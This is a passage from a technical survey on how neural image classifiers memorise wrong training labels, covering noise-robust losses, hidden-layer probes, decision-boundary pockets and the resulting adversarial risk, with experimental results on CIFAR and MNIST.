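In 2026, Lemire Paquin and colleagues showed that any classification loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label. To obtain the symmetric part, subtract the loss's average over all the possible labels. For cross-entropy, the term log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c)) is the same for every label and cancels, leaving

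−z_y + (z_1 + … + z_c)/c.

This is the multi-class unhinged loss. Its pull on the supplied label's logit is always 1 − 1/c, or 0.9 with ten classes, so it treats every example equally at the level of the logits. In the ten-class example, correct labels start with four times the total pull of wrong ones, and they keep that advantage throughout training because the unhinged loss maintains the pull of labels the network has already fitted. MAE instead weakens the pull of labels to which the network assigns low probability.

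The unhinged loss has no minimum, because larger logits can always reduce it. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore rescaled each image's logits to a fixed length. They also mixed the unhinged loss with MAE and called the result α-MAE. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and measured test accuracy with clean labels and with 40 per cent symmetric noise.

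| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Generalised | 93.5% | 74.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

A symmetric loss can therefore learn CIFAR-100 nearly as well as cross-entropy, so symmetry alone does not explain MAE's failure there. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because only the new losses used rescaled logits, and the rescaling may itself hinder memorisation.

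The learning-rate schedule also had a large effect. On CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent asymmetric noise, the unhinged loss reached 42.6 per cent accuracy and cross-entropy 45.5 per cent when the learning rate fell gradually. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for the first 95 per cent of training, the unhinged loss reached 64.8 per cent and cross-entropy 49.1 per cent. This agrees with Lin and Bradic's finding that the memorisation ratio jumped when the learning rate fell.

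### Minimax losses

Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, trace the underfitting of MAE and generalised cross-entropy to the softmax. Combined with it, both losses are non-convex in the logits, so gradient descent can get stuck in flat regions. They instead minimise the worst expected loss over all the distributions that roughly match the average features in the training data. This leads to a different formula for turning logits into probabilities, and makes the training loss convex in the logits. (The whole problem is still non-convex for a deep network.)

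The convex version of MAE reached 62.2 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, close to the 64.7 per cent for cross-entropy. With 40 per cent symmetric noise it did no better than cross-entropy, at 42.0 per cent against 42.3. The minimax version of generalised cross-entropy reached 52.7 per cent with the same noise, slightly above the ordinary version's 51.4. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent symmetric noise, the ordinary version was slightly ahead, at 83.8 per cent against 83.5. Bondugula and colleagues used the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so their results give little evidence about memorisation late in training.

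Their gradient has the same form as that of cross-entropy, but it replaces the softmax probability with a worst-case probability that is less extreme. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95, as in the ten-class example, and the loss parameter has its default value of 1.4. A correct label then has a pull of about 0.67, compared with 0.91 for a wrong label with a probability of 0.01. The correct labels would have about three times the total pull of the wrong ones, for much the same reason as with the unhinged loss.

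### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues tested the gradient account more directly. They kept cross-entropy and added a term to offset the pull of the wrong labels. For each image they stored a target t, a running average of the network's past output probabilities, and trained on

loss = −log p_y + λ log(1 − p·t),

where p·t is the sum over classes of p_k t_k. The second term falls as the network's output moves closer to its earlier predictions. The gradient on the logits becomes p − y + λg, where

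g_k = −p_k(t_k − p·t)/(1 − p·t).

Take a photograph of a deer, two classes, and a network that gives "deer" a probability of 0.9 both now and in its running average. Then p·t is 0.82 and g for "deer" is −0.4. With λ set to 3 for illustration, the gradients on the "deer" logit are:

| Supplied label | Cross-entropy | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Cat | +0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

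A negative gradient raises the logit. The extra term outweighs the wrong label, so training continues to raise the "deer" logit even on the mislabelled image. It also keeps the gradient large on the correctly labelled image, where cross-entropy now contributes almost nothing. If the network had no preference between the classes, g would be zero. The method therefore reinforces whatever the network learned early, including a systematic labelling error if the network learned that first.

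Liu and colleagues measured these terms with the same network and noisy labels they had used to track early learning. On mislabelled images the extra term cancelled the cross-entropy term, and the network kept learning from the correct labels without memorising the wrong ones. In their main comparison, with 40 per cent of labels redrawn, their method reached a test accuracy of 89.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 68.3 on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.9 and 48.2 for cross-entropy. They took their baselines from Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments. With class-dependent noise at a flip probability of 40 per cent, the method reached 90.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.1 for cross-entropy.

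The choice of extra term also mattered. When Liu and colleagues used the same kind of target but penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, the network overfitted the targets. A target based on early predictions is therefore not enough without a gradient that offsets the wrong labels. Because the extra term both cancels the wrong labels and strengthens the correct ones, the experiment does not show how much each effect contributes to the benefit.

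### How far cross-entropy is the cause

In ordinary training runs, the loss function strongly affects how many wrong labels a network fits. The share fell from 75.0 to 6.5 per cent with IMAE.

Over-parameterised networks can memorise wrong labels when trained with square loss or MAE as well as with cross-entropy, which mainly makes them do so sooner and more completely. Networks trained with square loss also fit random labels. When square loss is applied to the raw outputs without softmax, its gradient is proportional to z_k − y_k, so a label that disagrees with the output still produces a large gradient. MAE is also lowest on a finite training set when the network fits every label, and its advantage is that gradient descent approaches that point slowly.

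## What memorisation changes in the hidden layers

A network that fits wrong labels may lose test accuracy for either of two reasons. Training may have reshaped the hidden layers to fit individual labels, so that they lost the features that distinguish classes such as deer and cats. Or the features may remain, and the final layers may map them to the wrong classes. In the second case, much of the accuracy should be recoverable without retraining the network.

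### Reading a hidden layer with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier whose input is the activity of one hidden layer. If the probe can identify the true classes of new images, the layer must contain information about those classes. Alain and Bengio, who popularised linear probes, avoided probing networks that fit random labels because they expected the measurements to be "entirely meaningless".

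Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, probed networks trained on partly wrong labels. They used eight combinations of network and dataset, covering fully connected networks, small convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, with between 0.3 and 40 million parameters. They redrew 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the training labels at random, so in the ten-class datasets 18, 36, 54 or 72 per cent of all labels were wrong. They trained each network until it fitted at least 99 per cent of its labels or reached 500 epochs.

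Their probe works in three steps:

1. Run every training image labelled "deer" through the network, including those labelled "deer" by mistake, and record the layer's activity on each image as a vector.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation in these vectors, measured from the origin. These directions span the "deer" subspace. Do the same for every other label.
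3. For a new image, measure the angle between its activity vector and each subspace, and choose the label with the smallest angle.

If x is the activity vector and p_1 to p_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span a label's subspace, the smallest angle belongs to the label with the largest value of

(x·p_1)² + … + (x·p_k)².

Suppose a layer has three units and its activity on a new image is (3, 2, 1). If the "deer" subspace is spanned by the first two axes and the "cat" subspace by the last two, the squared components sum to 13 for "deer" and 5 for "cat". The activity is therefore about 16 degrees from the "deer" subspace and 53 degrees from the "cat" subspace, so the probe classifies the image as "deer".

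The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network. The table compares their accuracy on test images, with the probe applied to whichever layer gave the best result.

| Network and data | Classifier | 18% wrong | 36% wrong | 54% wrong | 72% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Network | 87.4% | 73.3% | 54.2% | 32.1% |
| | Probe | 96.9% | 96.5% | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Network | 77.7% | 61.4% | 43.3% | 25.6% |
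| | Probe | 83.6% | 81.9% | 80.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Network | 67.4% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| | Probe | 67.1% | 62.0% | 57.7% | 43.9% |

The probe beat the network in 31 of the 32 combinations of network, dataset and noise level, though sometimes by very little. The exception was ResNet-18 with 18 per cent of labels wrong. Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy slightly inflates the probe's result, but that cannot explain gaps of 20 points or more.

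A probe built from wrong labels can work for the same reason that early learning does. Random errors are spread thinly over the classes, so images of real deer still have the most influence on the "deer" subspace. Systematic errors would not be spread out like this, and Ketha and Ramaswamy tested only random ones.

### How much of the probe's accuracy comes from training

Even an untrained network passes on a good deal of information about the image, so high probe accuracy does not prove that a trained network has kept what it learned. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore also applied the probe to networks with random weights. Except at low noise levels, these probes also beat the trained networks' own test accuracy. In most cases, though, probing at least one layer of the trained network gave higher accuracy than probing the random network, which suggests that some learned features had survived.

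The fully connected MNIST network with 72 per cent of labels wrong was an exception. The probe scored 83.4 per cent, compared with the network's 32.1, but it did even better on the same network before training. Stopping that network's training at the best epoch would also have given over 90 per cent. The hidden layers had therefore lost some information, at least in a form that this probe could use.

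The probe was sometimes much worse at identifying the true classes of mislabelled training images than at classifying test images. On AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent of labels redrawn, it raised test accuracy from 20.5 to 31.4 per cent but identified the true class of only 0.4 per cent of the mislabelled training images. On a small convolutional network trained on MNIST with the same share redrawn, it identified the true class of 91 per cent. Hidden layers may therefore represent a memorised image differently from a new image of the same class. The probe may also contribute to the gap, because its subspaces are fitted to the mislabelled images and can accommodate them.

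Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the probe's accuracy through training for seven of the eight combinations in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. They call the accuracy that a probe can recover from a hidden layer "latent generalisation". In most networks, latent generalisation rose with the network's own test accuracy early in training. After the network's test accuracy peaked, it dropped sharply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less and then levelled off.

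The result depends on the type of probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used cross-entropy to train a standard linear probe on the same corrupted labels. In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy on at least one or two layers rose and fell with the network's accuracy. They suggest that it does worse than the subspace probe because it is trained to fit the corrupted labels, whereas the subspace probe only summarises the activity for each label. If so, a final layer trained with cross-entropy could misclassify new images even when the layer below still separates the true classes.

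### Recovering accuracy by editing the last layer

To test whether the network itself could use this information, Ketha and Ramaswamy designed a simpler probe with one direction per label. For each label k, they computed the first principal component of the layer's activity on all training images with that label and scaled it to length 1 to get v_k. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they chose the sign that made the average activity along v_k positive. The probe assigns a new image the label with the largest v_k·h, where h is the layer's activity on that image.

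This formula is almost the same as the one for the network's own logits, z_k = w_k·h + b_k. When the probe is applied to the last hidden layer, its directions can therefore replace the network's final weights:

w_k → v_k and b_k → 0.

The edited network then makes exactly the same predictions as the probe. The edit requires no further training, no true labels and no copy of the weights from an earlier epoch.

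In most of the networks, the edit immediately and clearly improved test accuracy at every epoch in the later part of training. In several of them, accuracy on the corrupted training labels settled near the share of labels that were correct, as one would expect if the edited network recognised the true classes and no longer reproduced the wrong labels. In these networks, the fit to the wrong labels must have depended heavily on the final weights.

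The improvement did not always last when training resumed. Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks at epoch 40 and then trained them on the same labels for another 60 epochs, with one run for each setting. Test accuracy usually fell again, though often less than it would have without the edit. The convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lost little accuracy at low and moderate noise levels. The one for CIFAR-10 soon returned to roughly the accuracy it would have had without the edit, and the fully connected CIFAR-10 network did worse than it would have without the edit at the highest noise level. The wrong labels still produce large gradients after the edit, so the network can learn them again.

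### Why ResNet-18 is different

The edit often failed on ResNet-18, and at lower noise levels it lowered test accuracy. No probe on this network's later layers did better than the network itself, so there was no better information in those layers for new final weights to use.

The subspace probe did best on ResNet-18's early layers, which have 16,384 activations per image. Its accuracy on the earliest of these layers hardly changed during training. At high noise levels, its accuracy on some early layers before training was already higher than the best test accuracy the network later reached. Much of the probe's advantage in the table therefore probably comes from the large number of early features, which would be useful even with random weights. The one-direction probe did much worse on these layers, so the information may not be in a form that a linear output layer could use.

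This exception is important because ResNet-18 is the most modern network in the study. However, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained it without the usual regularisers, and it reached only 80.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, so a well-tuned ResNet-18 might behave differently.

### Evidence that the later layers change most

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, examined the hidden layers without relying on a probe's predictions. Their main example was VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-100 with the labels of half the images shuffled. They used no weight decay or other regulariser.

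The study measured each layer's capacity, which describes how easily the layer's activity can be separated into classes. If P classes are divided at random into two groups and the layer has N features, the capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can still separate the two groups in most such divisions. With 50 images per class, the lowest possible capacity is 2/50, or 0.04, which occurs when images have nothing in common with others in their class.

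Stephenson and colleagues calculated the capacity twice for the images with shuffled labels, grouping them first by supplied label and then by true class. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the capacity for the supplied labels was near 0.04 in every layer, while the capacity for the true classes rose with depth, much as it did for test images. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed, but the later layers had begun to group these images by their supplied labels and had become worse at separating the true classes.

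A second experiment tested whether the later layers were responsible for the fall in test accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues reset the weights of one layer in the fully trained network to their values at an earlier epoch. Resetting the last convolutional layer restored more than 90 per cent of the best early-stopped accuracy, even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. The early layers' gradients had not vanished during training, so a lack of training signal does not explain why the activity of those layers changed so little.

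Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, tested whether the features of a network that had fitted wrong labels were still useful for other tasks. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, with several kinds and levels of label noise. They then trained linear probes on the output of each of the network's four blocks to recognise 25 classes that the network had not been trained on.

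Label noise generally made only the fourth block's features less useful, but 80 per cent uniform noise affected all four blocks. The network's own accuracy at the last epoch was 82.9 per cent with correct labels, 54.6 per cent with 40 per cent uniform noise and 14.1 per cent with 80 per cent uniform noise.

Ortego and colleagues trained this network with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so the result may not carry over exactly to ordinary cross-entropy training. Their probes tested the features on new classes, so a block could lose some of the information that distinguishes the original 100 classes and still do well.

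### Information lost just before the output

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared layers without using labels at all. They asked whether images that are close together in one layer, A, are also close together in another, B. For N images, their measure is

Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × the average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A.

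A rank of 0 means that the image's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest in B. With 2,000 images and an average rank of 10, Δ is 0.01, so A predicts the distances in B very well. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and Δ is about 1. Δ from A to B can differ from Δ from B to A, which shows whether one layer is more informative than the other.

Umar and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, and convolutional networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10. In very wide networks, moderate label noise barely changed how the last hidden layer grouped the test images. It did change the logits, which the last hidden layer predicted closely when the labels were correct but much less well when they were noisy. The mismatch grew with the noise level.

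This supports the idea that wrong labels mainly affect the output, but only for very wide networks. In networks just large enough to fit the training set, hidden layers trained on correct labels were more informative than those trained on noisy ones. Umar and colleagues found that, as networks grew, features learned from correct labels became almost interchangeable with those of a network with random hidden weights, so a very wide layer may work well whatever labels it is trained on.

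Completely random labels did more damage. In Umar and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, a classifier trained with the true labels did worse on features learned from random labels than on features from random weights. When Ketha and Ramaswamy built their subspace probe from the true labels, however, at least one layer of every trained network did better than the untrained version. The results may differ because Ketha and Ramaswamy could choose the best of several layers, while Umar and colleagues tested a single hidden layer.

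### Does memorisation have a location?

By contrast, Maini and colleagues (2023) found that memorisation of mislabelled and unusual examples is generally not confined to the last layers or to any other particular layers, according to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024). A small set of neurons scattered through the network can be responsible, and the set varies with the task, the architecture and the training procedure. Maini and colleagues measured gradients layer by layer, reset or retrained individual layers, and searched for the neurons most important to memorisation.

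Most of this is compatible with the results of Stephenson and colleagues, because they measured how whole classes are arranged in each layer and how accurate the network is on new images, whereas the search for critical neurons tested which parts of the network are needed to produce memorised labels. A few neurons in an early layer could pick out a detail peculiar to one mislabelled deer without noticeably changing how that layer arranges deer in general.

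The resetting experiments also do not fully establish where memorisation happens. If an early layer detects a detail in a mislabelled image and a late layer links that detail to the wrong label, resetting either layer could break the link. So when test accuracy recovers after a late layer is reset, this shows that memorisation depends on that layer, but earlier layers may also contribute. Similarly, finding a critical neuron in an early layer does not show that the layer has lost useful features.

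The evidence from Stephenson and colleagues supports the claim that most of the harm to new predictions arises in the later layers. It gives weaker support to the broader claim that these layers contain nearly all the memorisation. The probe results of Ortego and colleagues conflict with the broader claim but fit the narrower one, at least below the highest noise level.

The contrast between stable early layers and altered late ones may also depend on the architecture. Sharon and Dar trained ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for up to 4,000 epochs and compared each layer's activity at different points in training. In the transformer, the layers changed together, both when memorisation began and when the network had fitted all its labels. This happened with label noise and also with correct labels, where the network was memorising unusual images. In ResNet-18, the changes matched these phases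 in only some layers. In one run with correct labels, those layers included the first convolutional layer and the last block. This timing does not prove that a layer stores wrong labels, but it suggests that the contrast may not hold in transformers. The studies that found the contrast all used convolutional networks.

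## What memorised labels do to decision boundaries

A network that has memorised one photograph of a deer as "cat" still classifies most other deer correctly. Its prediction must therefore change somewhere between that photograph and the most similar deer photograph that it classifies correctly. A network that fits more wrong labels has more of these changes, and some may lie very close to ordinary images.

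### A pocket around each wrong label

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image, or 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. A classifier divides this space into regions by predicted class. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the points where an arbitrarily small change to the input can switch the prediction from one class to the other. In a typical network, the two classes tie for the highest logit at these points.

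Suppose an image of a deer labelled "cat" is surrounded by correctly labelled deer images. If the network fits all these labels, every path from the mislabelled image to one of its neighbours crosses a boundary, so the image sits in a pocket of "cat" among the deer. If the "cat" logit at the image is higher than every other logit by at least m, and these differences change by at most L per unit of distance, the pocket extends at least m/L in every direction. Training with cross-entropy keeps increasing m after the network has fitted the label, which widens the pocket unless L grows too.

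A pocket lowers ordinary test accuracy only if new images fall inside it, but many more images may lie just outside. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. If a pocket has radius r, the inputs within a distance ρ of it fill a ball that is larger by a factor of

((r + ρ)/r)^d.

If data were spread evenly in ten dimensions, 5,000 round pockets that each held one ten-millionth of it would cause errors on only 0.05 per cent of new inputs. But a change as long as a pocket's radius could move an input into the pocket from anywhere in a ball with twice that radius, which has 2^10, or 1,024, times the pocket's volume. If these larger balls did not overlap, they would contain 51 per cent of the data. Real images are not spread evenly, so this is not an estimate for CIFAR-10, but it shows how a network can be accurate and still have boundaries near much of its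 data.

### The critical sample ratio

Arpit and colleagues measured how many images lie near a boundary. They call an image x a critical sample if there is another input x′ with a different predicted class such that

|x_i − x′_i| ≤ r for every pixel value i.

The critical sample ratio is the fraction of images that are critical samples. It is calculated by comparing pairs of predictions, without using the true class. Arpit and colleagues set r to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice, and found the same pattern with other values.

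The search for x′ changed the pixel values in small steps guided by the gradient of the network's output, with random noise added to keep it from getting stuck where the gradient was zero. The search can miss an x′ that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

On held-out images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio was higher when more of the training labels were random. It rose greatly as the network moved from fitting the real pattern to fitting the random labels, while held-out accuracy fell. It also rose gradually when all the labels were correct, so an increase alone does not show that a network has memorised wrong labels.

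On training images, the ratio rose and then fell, because cross-entropy keeps pushing these images away from the boundary after the network has fitted them. Someone who measured only training images could therefore conclude that the boundaries were becoming simpler.

### Counting regions in a slice

Boundaries in 3,072 dimensions can't be drawn in full, but flat slices of them can be plotted easily. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took the plane through three training images, classified a grid of points on it and counted the connected regions with a single predicted class. Their fragmentation score is the average count over 1,000 such planes.

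ResNet-18 networks of different widths were trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, both with the original labels and with 20 per cent of the labels wrong. With wrong labels, the fragmentation score peaked sharply at a width of about 10, where the network had barely enough capacity to fit most of the training labels. At that width, even planes through three correctly labelled images broke up into many small regions. At the standard width of 64, the boundaries were much smoother, although the network had fitted almost all the wrong labels.

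Fitting wrong labels does not require heavily fragmented regions. Somepalli and colleagues also measured the distance from each image to the edge of its region in ten random directions. As network width increased beyond 10, this distance grew for both mislabelled and correctly labelled images, while test error fell. If the pockets around wrong labels caused most of the test error, larger pockets should have increased it. They conclude that most of the extra error near a width of 10 comes from oscillations that the network does not need to fit the labels.

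Their measurements provide less information about the pockets themselves. A plane through three images will almost never pass through a small pocket around a fourth, so the score mostly reflects how irregular the boundaries are in general. Random directions also seldom point towards the nearest boundary, which can be very close to an image even when the edge of its region is far away in most directions.

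Regions that look separate in a slice may be connected outside it. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested six networks trained on ImageNet. They built closed loops of images with the same predicted class, then tried to fill each loop with a surface of images of that class. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, at a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel. The regions may therefore be connected and have no holes that would prevent a loop from being filled, even if their boundaries lie close to natural images.

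This does not rule out enclosed pockets. The test would not detect one, because in three or more dimensions a loop can slide around it, as a rubber band can slip off a ball. Swaminathan and Akgün also did not train any network on deliberately wrong labels.

### Whether fragmentation predicts generalisation

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, found the same peak in smaller convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. During training, the number of regions followed the error on held-out images. Fragmentation also occurred in the hidden layers and decreased with depth.

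They then tested the measure on a public benchmark of trained image networks. The networks in each group were trained on the same dataset but differed in design or training settings, and the task was to rank them by the gap between training and test accuracy. Mouton and colleagues used planes through three images of one class and tried three measures: the number of regions, the share of the plane in regions that contained none of the three images, and the share that the network assigned to other classes. For the number of regions and the share assigned to other classes, the table gives the rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order. (The benchmark has no group 3.)

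| Group | Number of regions | Share assigned to other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Counting regions failed on group 1 and did poorly on group 7. On groups 6 to 9, which the benchmark reserves for final testing, the count averaged 17.0 under the benchmark's scoring system, while three rival measures scored 22.9, 24.2 and 27.3. The two measures based on area both scored 25.9, so the size of the stray regions seems to matter more than their number. The networks in each group share a dataset, so the benchmark does not directly test the effect of wrong labels.

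The cause of fragmentation is still unknown. Mouton and colleagues found that weight size alone could not explain it. Fragmentation can also increase without wrong labels. When Sharon and Dar trained ResNet-18 with correct labels on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, fragmentation increased while the network was memorising unusual images. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, it hardly changed.

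### How wrong labels create adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. For a classifier f and a maximum change of size ρ, the adversarial risk is

Pr[some input z within distance ρ of x has f(z) ≠ the true class of x],

where x is a new input drawn at random. With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary test error.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) identified memorised wrong labels as one cause of adversarial risk. For example, a small region of the input space might contain only images of deer, any two of them within ρ of each other. If one training image in the region is labelled "cat" and the network fits that label, every other deer in the region is within ρ of an input that the network classifies as "cat". All of them are then vulnerable to adversarial perturbations of size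 ρ, however small the area classified as "cat" is, and test accuracy may hardly change.

The chance that a region escapes is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and the region holds 0.1 per cent of the data. A training example then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of being in the region and having a wrong label. The expected number of such examples is five, and the chance that there are none is

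(1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ e^−5 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

If 1,000 regions of this size cover all the data, only about seven will contain no wrong label, and about 99.3 per cent of new inputs will be vulnerable. With 1 per cent of the labels wrong, the chance that a region contains no wrong label rises to e^−0.5, or 61 per cent, so about 39 per cent of new inputs will be vulnerable.

The theorem requires every region to contain a wrong label, which takes more data. With s regions, each holding at least a share c/s of the data, a noise rate of η and a permitted failure probability of δ, the required number of training examples is

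n ≥ (s/(ηc)) ln(s/δ).

If 1,000 equal regions cover all the data, the noise rate is 10 per cent and the failure probability is 1 per cent, n is about 115,000.

The theorem assumes that label errors are independent of the image and that the network fits every training label, though the loss need not be zero. It also assumes that small regions, each containing a single class, hold a large share of the data. This last assumption is the hardest to justify for photographs.

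In experiments on MNIST and a simplified version of it, Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training points. They also found that adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the wrong labels. This is consistent with the argument, because a network cannot give the correct answer throughout the neighbourhood of a mislabelled image and also fit its wrong label.

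### A more general theorem

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumption about single-class regions. Their theorem is for two classes. Choose any closed and bounded part of the input space, let μ be the share of the data in it, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

n ≥ (8N/(μη)) ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ/4.

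The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. First, at least half of the data in the chosen part belongs to one class. Second, after Paleka and Sanyal discard the balls that contain very little of that class, the remaining balls still hold at least half of the class's data. With enough training examples, each remaining ball is likely to contain a mislabelled member of the class, which makes the other members in that ball vulnerable.

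The guarantee is weaker when the balls cover all the data. With 1,000 such balls and the same noise rate and failure probability as before, the theorem requires about 976,000 examples to guarantee a risk of 25 per cent.

For real images, N can be vastly larger. If MNIST images could lie anywhere in the space of possible pixel values, a rough calculation by Paleka and Sanyal gives a requirement of more than 10^784 examples for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in the earlier experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, wrong labels already had a strong effect with 50,000. Images occupy only a small part of that space, but this does not seem to close the gap. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial error reached about 80 per cent with 70 per cent noise and changes of 0.001, and also with 10 per cent noise and changes of 0.004. If the data had k dimensions, the theorem would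 imply

(0.004/0.001)^k ≈ 0.7/0.1,

so k would be about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

No proof can close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A classifier can fit the wrong labels by changing its output only at the mislabelled points, and random points on the sphere are so far apart that a small perturbation can move almost no other input onto one of them. The classifier's adversarial risk approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, even when the number of training examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

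Real networks are probably vulnerable with far less data because of the shape of the pockets they form around mislabelled points. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a straight line in a plane. A classifier could form a T-shaped region around a mislabelled point, very narrow on the line but wide just above it. It would classify almost all new inputs on the line correctly, but a small upward change would move many of them into the wrong region. The example is artificial, though it agrees with earlier findings that adversarial examples often lie slightly outside the range of natural images.

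### Human errors do less damage

Randomly placed errors are nearly as harmful as errors placed by an attacker. Paleka and Sanyal compare them with an attacker who adds the same proportion of mislabelled points wherever they do the most harm. If random noise has a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, and the permitted change is twice as large, it causes at least half the attacker's adversarial risk. (This result counts only the risk from being close to a mislabelled point.)

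Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling errors caused less adversarial risk than symmetric noise at the same rate, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-34 networks on crowd workers' labels, of which about 9 per cent were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent for CIFAR-100, until the networks fitted all the labels. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

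Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby. Few new inputs are therefore likely to fall in a pocket around such an image. As evidence, they found that the images people mislabelled in CIFAR-10 had higher leave-one-out memorisation scores than average, which suggests that they were atypical. Another possible reason is that human errors are partly systematic, so a network can fit some of them by shifting an existing boundary instead of forming a separate pocket for each image.

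### Vulnerability without pockets or wrong labels

Noise can make a model vulnerable even if the model is too simple to form pockets. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression, in which the prediction is x·w for a weight vector w and the noise is in numerical targets instead of class labels. Changing the input by a distance α can change the prediction by as much as α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The adversarial risk, here an average squared error, is therefore at least

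ordinary risk + the average of α²‖w‖².

Hao and Zhang take the shortest weight vector w that fits every training target exactly. When the conditions for benign overfitting hold, the ordinary risk of this solution approaches zero as the training set grows. But if the noise is not too small, ‖w‖ grows without limit, and so does the adversarial risk. Without noise, w is a projection of the true weight vector, so it cannot be longer than that vector and the model stays robust. They prove a similar result for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model.

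Sanyal and colleagues found that removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust. They suspect that poor internal representations also make networks vulnerable, and used simple theoretical models to show that the choice of representation can greatly change how robust a classifier is.

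## How much test accuracy is lost

Wrong labels can lower ordinary test accuracy in two ways. Each one replaces a correct label, so the network has fewer correct examples to learn from. A network that fits the wrong label may also misclassify similar new images. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing a network trained on the whole corrupted dataset with one trained on only the correctly labelled part.

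### Missing examples and active harm

Song, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification*, replaced 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which made about 18 per cent of all the labels wrong. A wide residual network trained on all the images had a test error of 11.5 per cent. They report an error of 4.25 per cent for training on "the clean examples". This apparently means the uncorrupted images alone, because the error with every label correct was 3.7 per cent. If so, removing about a fifth of the images raised the error by about half a percentage point, and keeping them with corrupted labels raised it by about another seven.

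They also tested a method that removes suspected errors during training. It trains on all the data at a high learning rate, drops the images with unusually high losses, and continues training on the rest. The table compares accuracy with and without removal.

| Dataset | Labels redrawn | All labels correct | Corrupted, nothing removed | Corrupted, suspected errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.7% |
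| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 96.3% | 84.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 81.6% | 69.6% | 77.2% |
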